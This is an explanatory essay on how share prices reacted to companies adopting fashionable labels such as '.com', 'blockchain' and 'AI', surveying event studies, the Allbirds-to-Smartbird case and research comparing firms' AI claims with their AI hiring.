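In February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, Parker's *Dot-Com or Not-com?* reported that start-ups were already thinking of dropping ".com" from their names because people had begun to associate it with short-lived companies and offensive television advertising. By December, companies were removing it as quickly as they had once added it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). "It's like having a scarlet letter on your chest," said Lance Trebesch, a manager at the Internet consulting firm Viant. Nearly all the renamed companies told the newspaper that the change reflected something real. ETeam.com, for instance, which made emergency management software, became E Team because it did not want people to mistake it for an online shop.

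Cooper, Khorana and colleagues studied these reversals in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (2005). According to Rau's summary on his page *Name Changes*, far fewer firms added ".com" after the crash of mid-2000, and many more removed it. Firms that removed it had a cumulative abnormal return of about 64 percent over the sixty days around the announcement. Rau told Singh that some of these firms had earlier gained from adding it.

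The estimate is imprecise. Defanti gives a lower figure for the study, 53 percent over 61 days, with a t-statistic of 2.32. This implies a standard error of about 23 points, so the true average could plausibly be from 8 to 98 percent. The two-day gain, 10.6 percent, is less affected by other events at these firms during a chaotic market.

Investors could have been right to value a firm more highly both when it joined the Internet and when it left, if conditions changed in between. Suppose they reasonably expected online businesses to earn a lot in 1999 and very little in 2001. A firm that really moved into the business in 1999 and out of it in 2001 would deserve a higher price both times. The gains are hard to justify only if the firm changed its name but not its business. The argument therefore depends on the comparison between categories, which includes ten non-Internet firms.

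### The same experiment with mutual funds

Mutual funds offer a cleaner test because they must disclose their holdings, so researchers can check whether a new name matches what a fund owns. In *Changing Names with Style*, Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005) studied funds that renamed themselves to match the investment style then in fashion, for example by adding "growth" when fast-growing companies were doing well, or "value" when cheap ones were.

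Money flowing into a mutual fund doesn't raise its share price, since the fund issues new shares at the value of its holdings. The researchers therefore measured *abnormal flow*, the money that came in beyond what they would otherwise have expected. The funds lost about 5 percent of their assets to abnormal outflows in the year before the name change, according to Rau, and gained 28 percent in the year after it, with no improvement in performance. A fund with $100 million that charges 1 percent a year would collect an additional $280,000 in annual fees on an extra $28 million.

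The increase was similar whether or not the fund's holdings matched its new name. This is stronger evidence that investors were paying for the label alone than the dot-com study provides. Sceptics could do little except stay away, because investors cannot sell mutual funds short.

Later research on a different naming fashion gives a weaker result. Since 2016, many funds have added environmental, social and governance (ESG) terms to their names. In *Greenwashing with Style*, researchers studied 2,292 of these changes and found an abnormal inflow of about 14 percent over a year. The funds' ESG ratings improved on average, so many of the new names were at least partly accurate, but ordinary investors put in extra money whether or not a fund's ratings had improved. *Renaming with Purpose*, which covers 1,057 share classes of funds between 2016 and 2022, reports mixed evidence on whether a new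 name attracts money at all, although the effect seems significant for European funds. The size of the effect evidently varies with the fashion and the place.

### Attention or information

Rau attributes the dot-com effect to limited attention. Investors cannot study thousands of companies, so they react before they have fully processed what they know. In 1999, the easiest way to find Internet shares was to look for ".com" in the name. This would explain why gains were similar across categories, why they were largest when Internet shares were most fashionable, and why removing ".com" helped once investors had begun to avoid it.

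The main alternative explanation is that a new name gives investors information, because managers could use it to announce a serious move into a new business. Investors can rely on such an announcement only if it costs more for firms that aren't making the move. A name change can be very expensive for a large company. Defanti cites estimates of $13 million for Andersen Consulting's change to Accenture, plus an advertising budget of $170 million. A tiny company with few customers and no famous brand can change its name for a small fraction of that, so investors could learn little about how serious it was from the addition of ".com".

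Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, found some support for the information view. Share prices rose significantly more when a dot-com name change came with other strategic moves than when it was purely cosmetic. But Defanti shows why this is difficult to interpret. One firm that Lee counted as strategic had also announced a change of control and a stock split. Another, Bridgeport Communications, became WealthHound.com because of an acquisition four days earlier. Investors may have been responding to the other news, in which case the larger gain is not evidence about the effect of the name.

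Lee's result is compatible with the similar gains across categories, because Lee looked at what else a firm was announcing, while Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau looked at how much Internet business it had. Investors could easily have paid more for a firm that changed its name, and more still if it also announced a deal, while ignoring its existing business.

Lee's 114 firms gained only 2.7 percent over three days, against 18 percent over two days in the other study, and the different windows cannot account for the gap. Part of the reason may be that Lee's sample began in 1995, before the fashion peaked, and probably contained a different mix of firms. The 2.7 percent gain is much closer to the usual reaction to a new name, which is a reason not to apply the famous 74 percent figure to every firm that took part in the boom.

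Results from outside the United States are less favorable to name changes. *What's in a Name?* (Josev, Chan and Faff, 2004) studied 107 Australian companies that changed their names between 1995 and 1999 and found some evidence of negative abnormal returns, mostly after major changes. The sample covers name changes of every kind, with dot-com firms as one subgroup, so the overall result does not show that Australian investors punished firms for adding ".com", only that a new name has no automatic benefit, even during a boom. Investors in Hong Kong apparently could tell cosmetic changes from real ones. According to *Corporate name changes* (2011), share prices there rose when a firm gave a merger, a restructuring or a new line of business as its reason, but did not react when the reason was clarity or reputation.

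Defanti describes a study by Ferris of American firms that took high-tech-sounding names, with endings such as "onics" or "ex", between 1983 and 1985, when the market was calmer. Shares of firms whose earnings later rose gained 8.9 percent over the five days around the announcement, while shares of firms whose earnings later fell lost 5.8 percent. If those results hold up, investors in the early 1980s could distinguish good firms from bad ones when the name changed. The dot-com study found that investors did not distinguish between firms by type of business in 1998 and 1999, which suggests that outsiders learn least from a label when it is most in demand.

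### Share prices and the progress of the Internet

The Internet was advancing quickly in 1999, but the price jumps were not a good measure of its progress. The average gain was almost nine times as large in busy months as in quiet ones, within a period of at most two years, and the technology did not change by anything like that amount from month to month. By late 2000, investors were rewarding firms for dropping the label. A forecaster who treated these price reactions as a measure of technical progress would have concluded that the Internet had stalled or gone backwards, yet the number of people using it kept growing throughout the crash.

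The name changes are equally poor evidence that the Internet was overrated. Investors who overpaid for a small firm with a new name may have been right about the Internet. Many general predictions of the time, such as that people would do much of their shopping online, came true, though often later and through different companies. Overpricing of this kind is evidence about how investors chose shares, and they can pay too much for a badly chosen share even in a very successful industry.

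The number of firms changing their names, and the size of the share-price reaction, are more useful as measures of enthusiasm. A forecaster could have inferred from them that prices of Internet shares had become unreliable and that tiny firms with new names warranted an especially large discount, but not how long this would last.

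## Blockchain and AI name changes, 2015 to 2026

The dot-com study followed its firms for less than six months, and Internet shares were rising for most of that time. Researchers had a better chance to look for a reversal with *blockchain*, a type of shared digital ledger that underlies the digital currency Bitcoin. One bitcoin cost $900 in January 2017 and more than $19,500 at its peak that December, then lost most of that value during 2018, so a single study could cover both the rise and the fall.

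### Vague plans and real products

Stephanie Cheng and three other accounting researchers studied how American companies first told investors about their interest in blockchain, and summarised the work in *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They searched every Form 8-K filed from January 2009 to June 2018. US listed companies file this form to report a material event soon after it happens. The researchers found 736 filings from 224 companies that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency, but had the data they needed for only 82 of the companies.

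They then read each company's first such filing. They called a company "speculative" if the filing showed no significant commitment to blockchain and no track record in it, and "existing" otherwise. Speculative companies tended to mention blockchain vaguely, for example when reporting a new board member or a future plan. Existing companies reported acquisitions, products or a decision to accept payment in bitcoin. Speculative companies accounted for the surge in filings after January 2017 and made up 77 percent of the filers, which would leave only about 19 existing companies.

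Shares in the speculative companies jumped around the filing date and lost most of the gain within 30 days, while shares in the existing companies barely moved. The journal version, *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, measures the jump over seven days and reports that it was bigger when Bitcoin was rising faster.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that vague plans moved share prices more than real products did because investors already knew about the existing companies' activities, so the 8-K gave them no news. A study by Autore, Clarke and Jiang of 207 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq is consistent with this, because it looked at the first public announcement of each company's blockchain investment. CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements*, which summarises a 2019 draft of the study, reports that the average share gained about 15 percent relative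 to a benchmark and lost about 10 percentage points of that over the next month or two.

The draft also compares different kinds of company. Its returns are buy-and-hold abnormal returns, which compound instead of adding up daily figures:

| Group of companies | Five days before to five days after | Five days before to 65 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced blockchain investment | 32% | 18% |
| Preliminary investment | 7.3% | 0.9% |
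| Lowest-priced third of shares | 39% | 15% |
| Highest-priced third of shares | −0.4% | −1.3% |
| After Bitcoin's best months | 37% | 6.0% |
| After Bitcoin's worst months | 0.8% | 3.5% |

Investors initially paid more for advanced projects than for preliminary ones, and companies with advanced projects kept more than half of their gain. Companies that announced after one of Bitcoin's best months initially gained 36 points more than those that announced after one of its worst, but three months later the difference was only 2.5 points. CXO Advisory cautions that the sample is small for so many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

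The largest study, *I am a blockchain too* (2020) by Cahill and colleagues, covers 713 announcements by companies around the world. The companies' shares had an average abnormal return of about 5 percent on the day of the announcement. Returns were higher for American firms, for smaller firms, and for announcements in late 2017 and early 2018. Speculative announcements again had higher returns than others. American 8-K filings produced about the same returns as other American announcements, so looking only at 8-Ks probably didn't distort Cheng and colleagues' results much.

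All three studies found that the reaction depended on how Bitcoin was doing. Cahill and colleagues think investors confused Bitcoin with blockchain and treated Bitcoin's price as a forecast for the technology. They acknowledge that something else, such as a general appetite for risk, could have driven both Bitcoin's price and the reaction. Either way, the size of the reaction was a poor guide to whether companies would find profitable uses for blockchain, since Bitcoin's price has little bearing on whether, say, a shipping company can save money with a shared ledger.

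Few of the projects seem to have been delivered. Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021), in *The differential impact of corporate blockchain-development as conditioned by sentiment*, examined 156 companies that announced blockchain projects between January 2017 and July 2019 and found no evidence that any had delivered one, though some had had little time to do so. The speculative announcements nonetheless produced abnormal gains of more than 40 percent. The researchers also estimated that speculative firms with no technology background became 1.7 percentage points more likely to default within a year, and that rating agencies had not allowed for this.

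### Companies that took blockchain names

*The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, examines 82 corporate name changes in 13 countries between December 2015 and June 2019. In 31 of them the company took a name associated with blockchain or cryptocurrency, and the other 51 served as a comparison. The paper excludes companies worth less than $50 million and those whose shares often went hours without a trade, so the bid-ask spread should have distorted the returns it measured much less than it did in the dot-com study.

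The companies with blockchain names had an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of 32 percent by the day after the announcement, against 5.5 percent for the comparison group. After 20 trading days, the average was 5 percent for the blockchain group and about zero for the comparison group. The blockchain group's average was 3.5 percent after 30 days and 0.78 percent at the end of the follow-up, which the researchers describe as six months.

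They call this last figure a "permanent" premium, but it is much too small to distinguish from zero. Shares in the blockchain group had a daily standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points, so over six months of trading, chance alone would typically move the average of 31 such shares by more than 10 points. The reversal is much better established, because the average fell by almost 29 points between the first day and the thirtieth, and chance would typically move it by only about 5 over that period.

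The 32 percent jump may be too high an estimate for all companies that took such names. If the researchers measured market value during the study period, some tiny companies may have passed the $50 million minimum only because their shares had jumped, while those whose shares did not rise would have been left out. The jump ranged from 9 percent in Germany to 40 percent in the United States, and it was 53 percent for the 11 companies that changed their names in 2017.

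Profits in the blockchain group fell in the quarter after the name change, and Akyildirim and colleagues attribute this to the new name. But a company has the most reason to look for a new business when its main one is already failing, so that decline may have led to the name change.

At least one company later sought to drop "Blockchain" from its name, as many dot-com firms had dropped the dot-com label from theirs. A Canadian shell company became Fortress Blockchain in August 2018 and by April 2019 was applying to become Fortress Technologies.

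### Long Blockchain

The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a small drinks company listed on Nasdaq. In December 2017 it announced that it would become Long Blockchain Corp. and shift its main focus from tea to blockchain. Lamont puts the jump in its shares at almost 300 percent, and Wahba (2026), in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, at 500 percent. The figures probably differ because one uses the closing price and the other the day's high.

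Nasdaq delisted the company in April 2018. In July 2019, news came out that FBI agents had applied for a warrant to search for evidence of insider trading and securities fraud. According to Akyildirim and colleagues, the agents had been investigating a fraud at another firm when they found encrypted messages that appeared to discuss confidential information about the company. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, revoked the registration of the company's shares, which ended public trading in them. It also charged three people with insider trading around the announcement.

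Some buyers in cases like this may be running a *pump-and-dump* scheme, in which promoters buy a cheap share, spread exciting claims about it, and sell while other people are buying. A price jump can therefore begin with people who know the claim is worthless, which makes the jump an even poorer measure of what investors believe about the technology.

Other companies did follow through. Riot Blockchain was a developer of veterinary products called Bioptix until 2017, and its name change looked just as opportunistic. The SEC investigated the company, and Cioroianu and colleagues note that it paid more than $11 million for mining equipment reportedly worth about $2 million. Most companies renamed in 2017 deserved to be dismissed, but Riot became one of the largest bitcoin miners in the United States.

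### Counting AI name changes

Lamont found 33 AI-related name changes on the major US exchanges between the start of 2023 and April 2026. There were four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in early 2026. Most of the companies were *microcaps*, which have very small market values and usually little trading. Several had followed earlier fashions. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI, and the Singing Machine Company became Algorhythm Holdings.

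Lamont lists 11 of the 33 and says that, as far as he knows, none of those 11 had "eye-popping" price gains. The large jumps came in April 2026, first at Allbirds and then at Myseum, a social media company that added ".AI" to its name. Myseum's shares rose 129 percent in one day according to Lamont, and almost 150 percent according to Kitco's *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026).

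The count of 33 cannot show whether AI has inspired fewer opportunistic name changes than the Internet did. The dot-com study found 95 in two years, but almost all of those companies traded over the counter, and Lamont did not search that part of the market.

Farran (2026) reports in *AI Rebrands* that at least 28 US-listed companies had rebranded or pivoted towards AI since 2023. At their peaks, they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, an increase of 106 percent. More than half of that gain had disappeared by July 2026, and seven companies were worth less than before the change.

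Farran gives no source for these figures, but they probably come from the Financial Times. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026), an automatically generated survey of press reports and research, attributes the same $8.7 billion and 106 percent to the newspaper, along with a count of at least 27 companies.

The 106 percent is not comparable with the abnormal returns in the blockchain studies. It compares each company's starting value with its peak, which can be identified only in hindsight. Even if a company does nothing, a share with a daily standard deviation of 5 percentage points and no tendency to rise has roughly an even chance of trading almost 50 percent above its starting price at some point in the next year. By the end of the year, it will usually have lost part of that gain. The figure has no benchmark, and many technology shares rose over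 these years. Market value also increases when a company issues new shares, which does not make existing shareholders richer.

One company may also dominate the total. An increase of $8.7 billion, or 106 percent, implies a combined starting value of about $8.2 billion. According to Keenable, Cipher Mining's market value rose about 50 percent to almost $10 billion after it became Cipher Digital in February 2026, so it started at about $6.6 billion. If Cipher is in the count, as Farran's article suggests, it made up about four-fifths of the combined starting value, and 106 percent is a poor guide to the typical company's gain. Farran considers Cipher one of the more convincing cases, because large cloud companies want the data centres that former bitcoin miners can provide.

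A University of Utah study covered a broader group of companies that publicised a shift towards AI, whether or not they changed their names. Keenable reports that their average return relative to the market peaked at more than 53 percent around day 76. If that is right, the gains lasted longer than the typical blockchain gain, which had mostly disappeared after 30 days. The 53 percent figure is still a peak chosen with hindsight, though averaging over many companies reduces this problem.

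Large companies get a much weaker reaction. In *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, Kurter and Bhatti studied 138 AI investment announcements made from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.114 percent, which was not statistically significant. These companies announced investments, not name changes, so the contrast reflects the kind of news as well as company size.

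### From Allbirds to Smartbird

Allbirds made wool shoes and was worth more than $3 billion in 2021. In early 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million. On 15 April it announced that it had secured $50 million in financing, would rent out the specialised chips that run AI systems, and would call itself NewBird AI. Wahba points out that the company had never offered an AI product and had no experience of buying such chips or running data centres. By the end of that day its market value had risen from $22 million to $148 million.

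Lamont suggests that Allbirds shares jumped, unlike those of so many other renamed companies, because Allbirds was already a household name and so could become a *meme stock*, a share that small investors buy together because it is popular online. The camera company Kodak fits this explanation. In January 2018 its shares rose from $3.10 to $12.75 within a day after it announced a blockchain platform for image rights, even though it did not change its name.

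In June the company dropped the NewBird plan and became Smartbird. It hired Nadia Carlsten, who had led an AI infrastructure company in Denmark, as chief executive, and the shares rose about 50 percent on the news, according to Gizmodo's *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There*. But they ended June at $4.00, slightly below where they had started the month. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had no customers or data centres at the time, though it had doubled its announced financing to $100 million.

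Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the SEC, is much more cautious than its announcements. Investors had provided only $8.25 million of the $100 million and could choose whether to provide the rest. The report describes the AI business as "highly speculative, uncertain, unproven" and warns that market enthusiasm for AI may be "disconnected from our ability to benefit from it". Exaggeration is riskier in an SEC filing than in a press release.

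Allbirds profited from the excitement by selling about 2.6 million new shares between April and June. It received $15.4 million after costs, or about $5.96 a share, more than twice the price before the announcement. The sales increased the number of shares by about 30 percent and raised an amount equal to about 70 percent of the company's previous market value. In August, the company told investors that there was no longer substantial doubt about its ability to survive the next year, according to Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt* (2026). It credited the share sales, along with the sale of the shoe business, its borrowing and cost cuts.

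The price did not hold:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April, before the announcement | $2.49 | $22 million |
| 15 April, after the announcement | about $17 | $148 million |
| 28 October | $2.14 | $25 million |
| 20 November | $1.06 | about $12.5 million |

The October figures come from Equibles and the November price from Upstox's *Smartbird Share Price* (2026). Multiplying that price by the 11.8 million shares in issue gives the last market value, and Insider Monkey's *Smartbird Inc. (BIRD)* lists a very similar $12.6 million. In November the share price was about 94 percent below its 15 April level and 57 percent below its level before the announcement. These prices exclude a dividend that shareholders received in August.

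The October row also shows how market value can mislead. An investor who had owned the shares since before the announcement was down 14 percent, excluding the dividend, but the company's market value was up 15 percent because it had sold so many new shares. By the measure used in the Financial Times count, Allbirds would still have been a modest success at that point.

### The three waves compared

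The studies use different samples and windows, so the jumps in this table are only roughly comparable:

| Wave | Sample | Where the shares traded | Size of jump | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com, 1998 to 1999 | 95 name changes | Almost all over the counter | 74% over ten days | None found in 120 trading days |
| Blockchain, 2009 to 2018 | First 8-Ks of 82 firms (Cheng and colleagues) | US public companies | Strong for speculative firms, negligible for existing ones | Mostly gone within 30 days |
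| Blockchain, 2008 to 2018 | 207 first announcements (CXO Advisory) | New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq | 15% | About 10 points in one to two months |
| Blockchain, 2015 to 2019 | 31 name changes (Akyildirim and colleagues) | Exchanges in several countries | 32% by the next day | 3.5% left after 30 days |
| AI, 2023 to April 2026 | 33 name changes (Lamont) | Major US exchanges | None striking in 11 listed cases, but 582% for Allbirds and 129% for Myseum | Allbirds fell below its starting price |
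| AI, 2023 to July 2026 | At least 28 rebrands and pivots (Farran) | US-listed | 106% at the peak, in combined market value | More than half of the gain lost |

The dot-com wave is the only one without a clear reversal, and the only one that researchers stopped following before the boom ended. The blockchain gains shrank within weeks, sometimes while Bitcoin was still rising. This suggests that the dot-com gains might have lasted longer because buyers stayed enthusiastic for longer, or because over-the-counter shares were harder to short. There is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

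The blockchain studies also show that reactions to the same word vary widely by company. The highest-priced third of the shares in Autore, Clarke and Jiang's sample did not react, and Cahill and colleagues found larger returns for smaller firms. An average over all companies that mention a fashionable technology would hide that most of the reaction comes from a few tiny ones.

### When investors buy the wrong company

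Lamont cites cases of *name confusion*, in which a share rises because the company already has a fashionable word in its name, although it has announced nothing. These cases answer the efficient-market argument that the jumps described above were reasonable responses to news. On that argument, an iced tea company's prospects may really have improved when it moved into blockchain.

When quantum computing became fashionable in late 2024, shares soared at several companies that had "quantum" in their names but did no quantum computing. Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey industrial machinery company, has nothing to do with the island, but its shares swung widely when political news about Greenland broke in March 2025 and again in January 2026, rising 24 percent on one day that January. In March 2026, two other companies took names containing "Greenland", including Greenland Mines, formerly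 Klotho Neuroscience.

These cases avoid the usual problem of separating the effect of a new name from the effect of other news. Greenland Technologies didn't announce a move into any new business, so a change in its prospects can't explain why its shares rose.

But some buyers may not be confused. A trader who knows that Greenland Technologies makes machinery might still buy it, expecting less careful people to push up the price. Harrison and Kreps described this resale motive in 1978. Price data alone cannot show how many buyers made a mistake and how many were betting on other people's mistakes. In either case, the price carries no information about the island or, in the earlier example, about quantum computers.

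Mistaken identity also doesn't explain all the gains from AI name changes. People who bought Allbirds shares knew the company planned to enter the AI business, because it had just said so. If they made an error, it was overestimating the company's chances of success.

### From microcaps to Nvidia

Forecasters care much more about Nvidia's share price than about Myseum's, because Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models. Lamont asks whether crazy prices for tiny companies imply crazy prices for huge ones, and gives arguments for both answers.

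The case against rests partly on how different the companies are. Myseum's annual revenue was $550, and Nvidia's was $216 billion. Professional investors also study Nvidia closely, while few follow a company worth $22 million. In the event studies, blockchain announcements had no effect on the highest-priced shares, and AI announcements by the largest British companies had almost none. If large companies could raise their share prices by adding a fashionable word, some sign of it should have appeared in these results.

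The argument for a connection is that the jumps are evidence of what investors like, as the jumps in tiny Internet shares were in 1999, when investors were also overvaluing Cisco. Enthusiasm for AI could likewise raise demand for both Nvidia and Allbirds. Lamont adds that other minor signs of a bubble had been accumulating for two years, including unusual success among small investors and rising share prices at brokerage firms. In April 2026 he still doubted that the US market was in a bubble, mainly because companies had not begun to issue shares on the scale he would expect.

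How much a forecaster should raise their estimate of a bubble after such a jump depends on how often these jumps happen without one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that investors are overvaluing large AI companies. If episodes like Allbirds would occur in 90 percent of years with overvaluation and 50 percent of years without it, seeing one should raise the estimate to about 44 percent. If they would occur in 80 percent of years without it, the estimate should rise only to about 33 percent. Lamont's observation that microcaps behave strangely at all times supports something closer to the second calculation.

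If investors in 2025 had been willing to pay for any company with an AI label, at least some of that year's 17 name changes should have produced large gains. Lamont lists four of them and recalls nothing dramatic. A forecaster who counts only Allbirds and Myseum, and leaves out the name changes that produced no jump, will therefore overestimate how indiscriminate investors have been about AI.

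## What firms say about AI compared with whom they hire

Most of the companies that took AI names were tiny. Far more claims about AI come from ordinary firms, such as manufacturers, banks and retailers, whose executives mention it in investor calls or annual reports. Outsiders can check some of these claims because a firm that develops its own AI needs staff with unusual skills, who describe their jobs in online profiles. Researchers have therefore compared *AI talk*, what managers say about AI investment, with *AI walk*, the AI-skilled staff the firm employs. A firm with a lot of talk and little walk may be *AI washing*, which means exaggerating or inventing its AI use or investment.

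### Turning calls and résumés into numbers

Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, made one of the most detailed comparisons of what firms say about AI with whom they hire. Li used transcripts of *earnings calls*, in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts, from early 2016 to mid-2024. The study covers only the prepared remarks, because managers choose the topics there, while analysts steer the question session.

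Li first made a separate list of AI terms for each year, because "generative AI" took off only in 2023, years after "machine learning" and "big data" had become common. To make each list, Li trained a program called Word2Vec on that year's transcripts. It assigns 300 numbers to every word, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Li kept the 100 terms closest to "AI" in each year and scored each one by how close it was.

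A word list can't distinguish a firm that builds AI from one that worries about it. Li therefore gave the passages containing these terms to ChatGPT with eight questions about each. A passage counted only if the answers showed that the firm was actively investing in AI, was not outsourcing the work, needed AI skills from its employees, and was describing something current rather than past or planned. The score for a call is

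AI talk = 100 × (sum of each term's closeness × the number of times it occurs) / (total words in the call).

Suppose a call of 5,000 words mentions "artificial intelligence" three times, with a closeness of 0.9, and "machine learning" twice, with a closeness of 0.8. The weighted sum is 4.3, so the score is 0.086 per 100 words. That is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 0.009 because most calls score zero.

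The second measure comes from résumé data compiled by the company Revelio Labs:

AI walk = 100 × (jobs this quarter with an AI term in the description) / (all jobs with a description last quarter).

A firm with 3,000 such jobs, 12 of which mention AI, has a share of 0.4 percent, close to the average of 0.39 percent. Here too a few firms pull the average up, and the share was below 0.05 percent in half of the observations.

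The final sample has 721 listed US firms and 20,135 observations, each covering one firm in one quarter. Li excluded information and technology companies to study firms that invest in AI for their own business rather than to sell it. The sample also leaves out firms with fewer than 100 staff in the data and firms that never mentioned AI on a call.

To check the measures, Li compared them with later patents. A firm filed roughly 25 percent more AI patents in the next quarter when its walk was one standard deviation higher, and about 3 percent fewer when its talk was that much higher. This supports walk as a measure of AI that firms develop themselves, since inventors are on the payroll, but provides little evidence about firms that use AI they have bought.

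### Comparing firms and following one firm

Whether talk predicts hiring depends on the comparison. Consider two invented firms over two years:

| Firm and year | Mentions of AI per call | AI staff a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Large insurer, 2021 | 8 | 2.0% |
| Large insurer, 2022 | 12 | 2.0% |
| Small parts maker, 2021 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Small parts maker, 2022 | 5 | 0.2% |

The insurer talks more about AI than the other firm and has ten times the share of AI staff, so someone comparing the two would correctly conclude that more talk goes with a larger share. But each firm mentioned AI four more times in the second year and had no more AI staff afterwards, so within each firm, more talk didn't lead to more hiring. Economists make this second comparison by subtracting each firm's average from its figures, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as size or industry.

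In Li's data, too, firms that had talked more about AI in the past had more AI staff than other firms in the same industry and quarter. If a firm's talk was one standard deviation higher in each of the previous eight quarters, the AI share of its workforce was 0.67 standard deviations higher, or about 0.8 percentage points. When Li controlled for lasting differences between firms, this combined estimate fell from 0.67 to 0.002.

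The within-firm result is informative because its margins of error rule out anything above about 0.015, whereas the single-quarter estimates across firms ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Random errors in the talk score would push the within-firm estimate towards zero, and they matter more there because the comparison removes lasting differences between firms. But even if only a tenth of the remaining variation were genuine, a true effect of 0.67 would still show up as about 0.07, which is above the 0.015 limit.

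Li also found that before 2019 firms did follow talk about AI with hiring, with within-firm estimates that add up to about 0.33, and that the link then weakened. This is consistent with talk becoming less informative as AI became fashionable. However, each observation needs eight earlier quarters of talk and the data begin in 2016, so the "before 2019" group can include little more than 2018, which is weak evidence of a change between the two periods.

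### Evidence that disclosure is informative

Cao, Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*. They studied 10-K filings, the annual reports that US listed companies submit to the SEC, from 2010 to 2023. After reading 350 filings that mentioned "artificial intelligence", they drew up a list of 25 related terms. They tested the list on 700 more filings, adding terms until 99 percent of the automatic classifications agreed with their own reading. They then used ChatGPT to classify whether the roughly 800 words around each term concerned AI and what the firm used it for. The share of firms disclosing something about AI rose from 2.36 percent in 2010 to 20.02 percent in 2023.

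Firms with more AI-skilled staff were more likely to disclose their use of AI. *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*, the four researchers' summary of their study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the effect at 0.6 percent for each extra 1 percent of staff. They conclude that disclosures reflect real activity. Their abstract describes the staff measure as AI-related job postings, while the paper's text describes it as the share of employees with AI skills on their résumés. The two can differ because a firm can advertise jobs it never fills.

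The link between AI staffing and disclosure is statistically clear but small. In Li's sample, AI workers made up 1.8 percent of staff at a firm at the 95th percentile. Cao and colleagues estimate that going from no AI staff to that level would raise a firm's chance of disclosure by about one percentage point, at a time when a fifth of firms were disclosing. Size, market valuation and age also affected which firms disclosed.

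Cao and colleagues asked whether firms that have AI staff now are more likely to make disclosures about AI now, while Li asked whether a firm that talks about AI more than usual later hires more AI staff than usual. Li's comparison across firms agrees with theirs, so the two findings can both be right. Disclosures can tell an investor something about which firms are active in AI, but an investor should not infer that a firm has started hiring because it mentions AI more often this year than last.

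Even after accounting for each firm's share of AI staff, Cao and colleagues also found that firms disclosing AI grew faster the following year in sales, employment, capital spending and research spending. A disclosure may therefore carry information that staffing data lack, such as a plan to buy AI software. Managers may also be more inclined to write about new technology when their firms have good prospects for any reason.

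Managers' statements about investment in general do predict their spending. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* used ChatGPT to score how managers on conference calls expected capital spending to change. The score matched finance chiefs' survey answers and predicted actual spending for up to nine quarters. A plan to build a factory usually has a budget and a date, and analysts will ask about it on the next call, but a statement like "We are investing in AI" often comes without a budget or a date.

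*Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, by Basnet, Elias and colleagues, also separates vague claims from concrete ones. They read the business descriptions of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, from 2005 to 2018. They sorted each mention of AI by hand into *actionable* (a concrete plan to use AI), *speculative* (vague, with no detail a reader could act on) or *irrelevant* (unrelated to the firm's own use). About 60 percent were actionable.

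Only actionable mentions of AI raised a firm's value, which Basnet and colleagues measured as its market value relative to its assets. The effect was strongest the first time a firm made one. Firms lost value when their competitors made such mentions and they did not. Among blockchain companies, by contrast, vague plans had moved share prices more than real products. This may partly be because the blockchain studies measured prices over days, around a filing that reported news, while Basnet and colleagues measured value over the years after a long annual report. Most of their study period also came before AI was fashionable, when a firm had little to gain from an empty mention.

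### Share prices after talk and after hiring

Li published two sets of share-price results that partly disagree. The headline figures come from a later poster. When Li's measure of talk was one standard deviation higher, shares gained 0.2 percent relative to the market over the three days around the earnings announcement, but within a year that gain became a loss of 1.9 percent. Higher walk had no immediate effect but was associated with a gain of 9.3 percent over twelve months.

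The working paper of July 2025 gives a different picture of the longer run:

| | Working paper | Later poster |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as talk | Current in-house AI work | Plans for in-house AI work |
| What counts as walk | Jobs with an AI term in the description | Jobs that a language model also judged to involve in-house AI development |
| Talk, three days | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| Talk, about a year | +1.4%, or −1.2% if the firm had no AI staff in the next four quarters | −1.9% |
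| Walk, about a year | +25% | +9.3% |

In the working paper, AI talk was associated with lower returns only at firms with no AI staff, while the poster reports a reversal for AI talk overall. Li's sample is the same size in both, so the changed definitions probably account for much of the difference. The link between talk and lower returns deserves less confidence than the three-day gain, which is almost the same in both versions.

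The figures for walk also need careful interpretation. In the working paper, lasting differences between firms, industry conditions and a few other characteristics account for about 93 percent of the variation in walk. A typical movement within one firm is therefore only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the 25 percent gain corresponds to a far bigger change than most firms make. The return may not come from AI at all, since a firm with improving prospects can afford to hire specialists.

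A gain of 0.2 percent is much smaller than the jumps that followed name changes, but it can matter to a firm that is about to sell shares. According to the poster, firms sharply increased AI talk on calls held within a week of a share offering, without increasing walk, and the price reaction to that talk was about seven times as strong as at other times. If that means a gain of about 1.4 percent, a firm selling $300 million of shares would raise about $4 million more. Li finds that after ChatGPT's release, AI talk rose far more among managers whose pay depends on the share price than among other managers.

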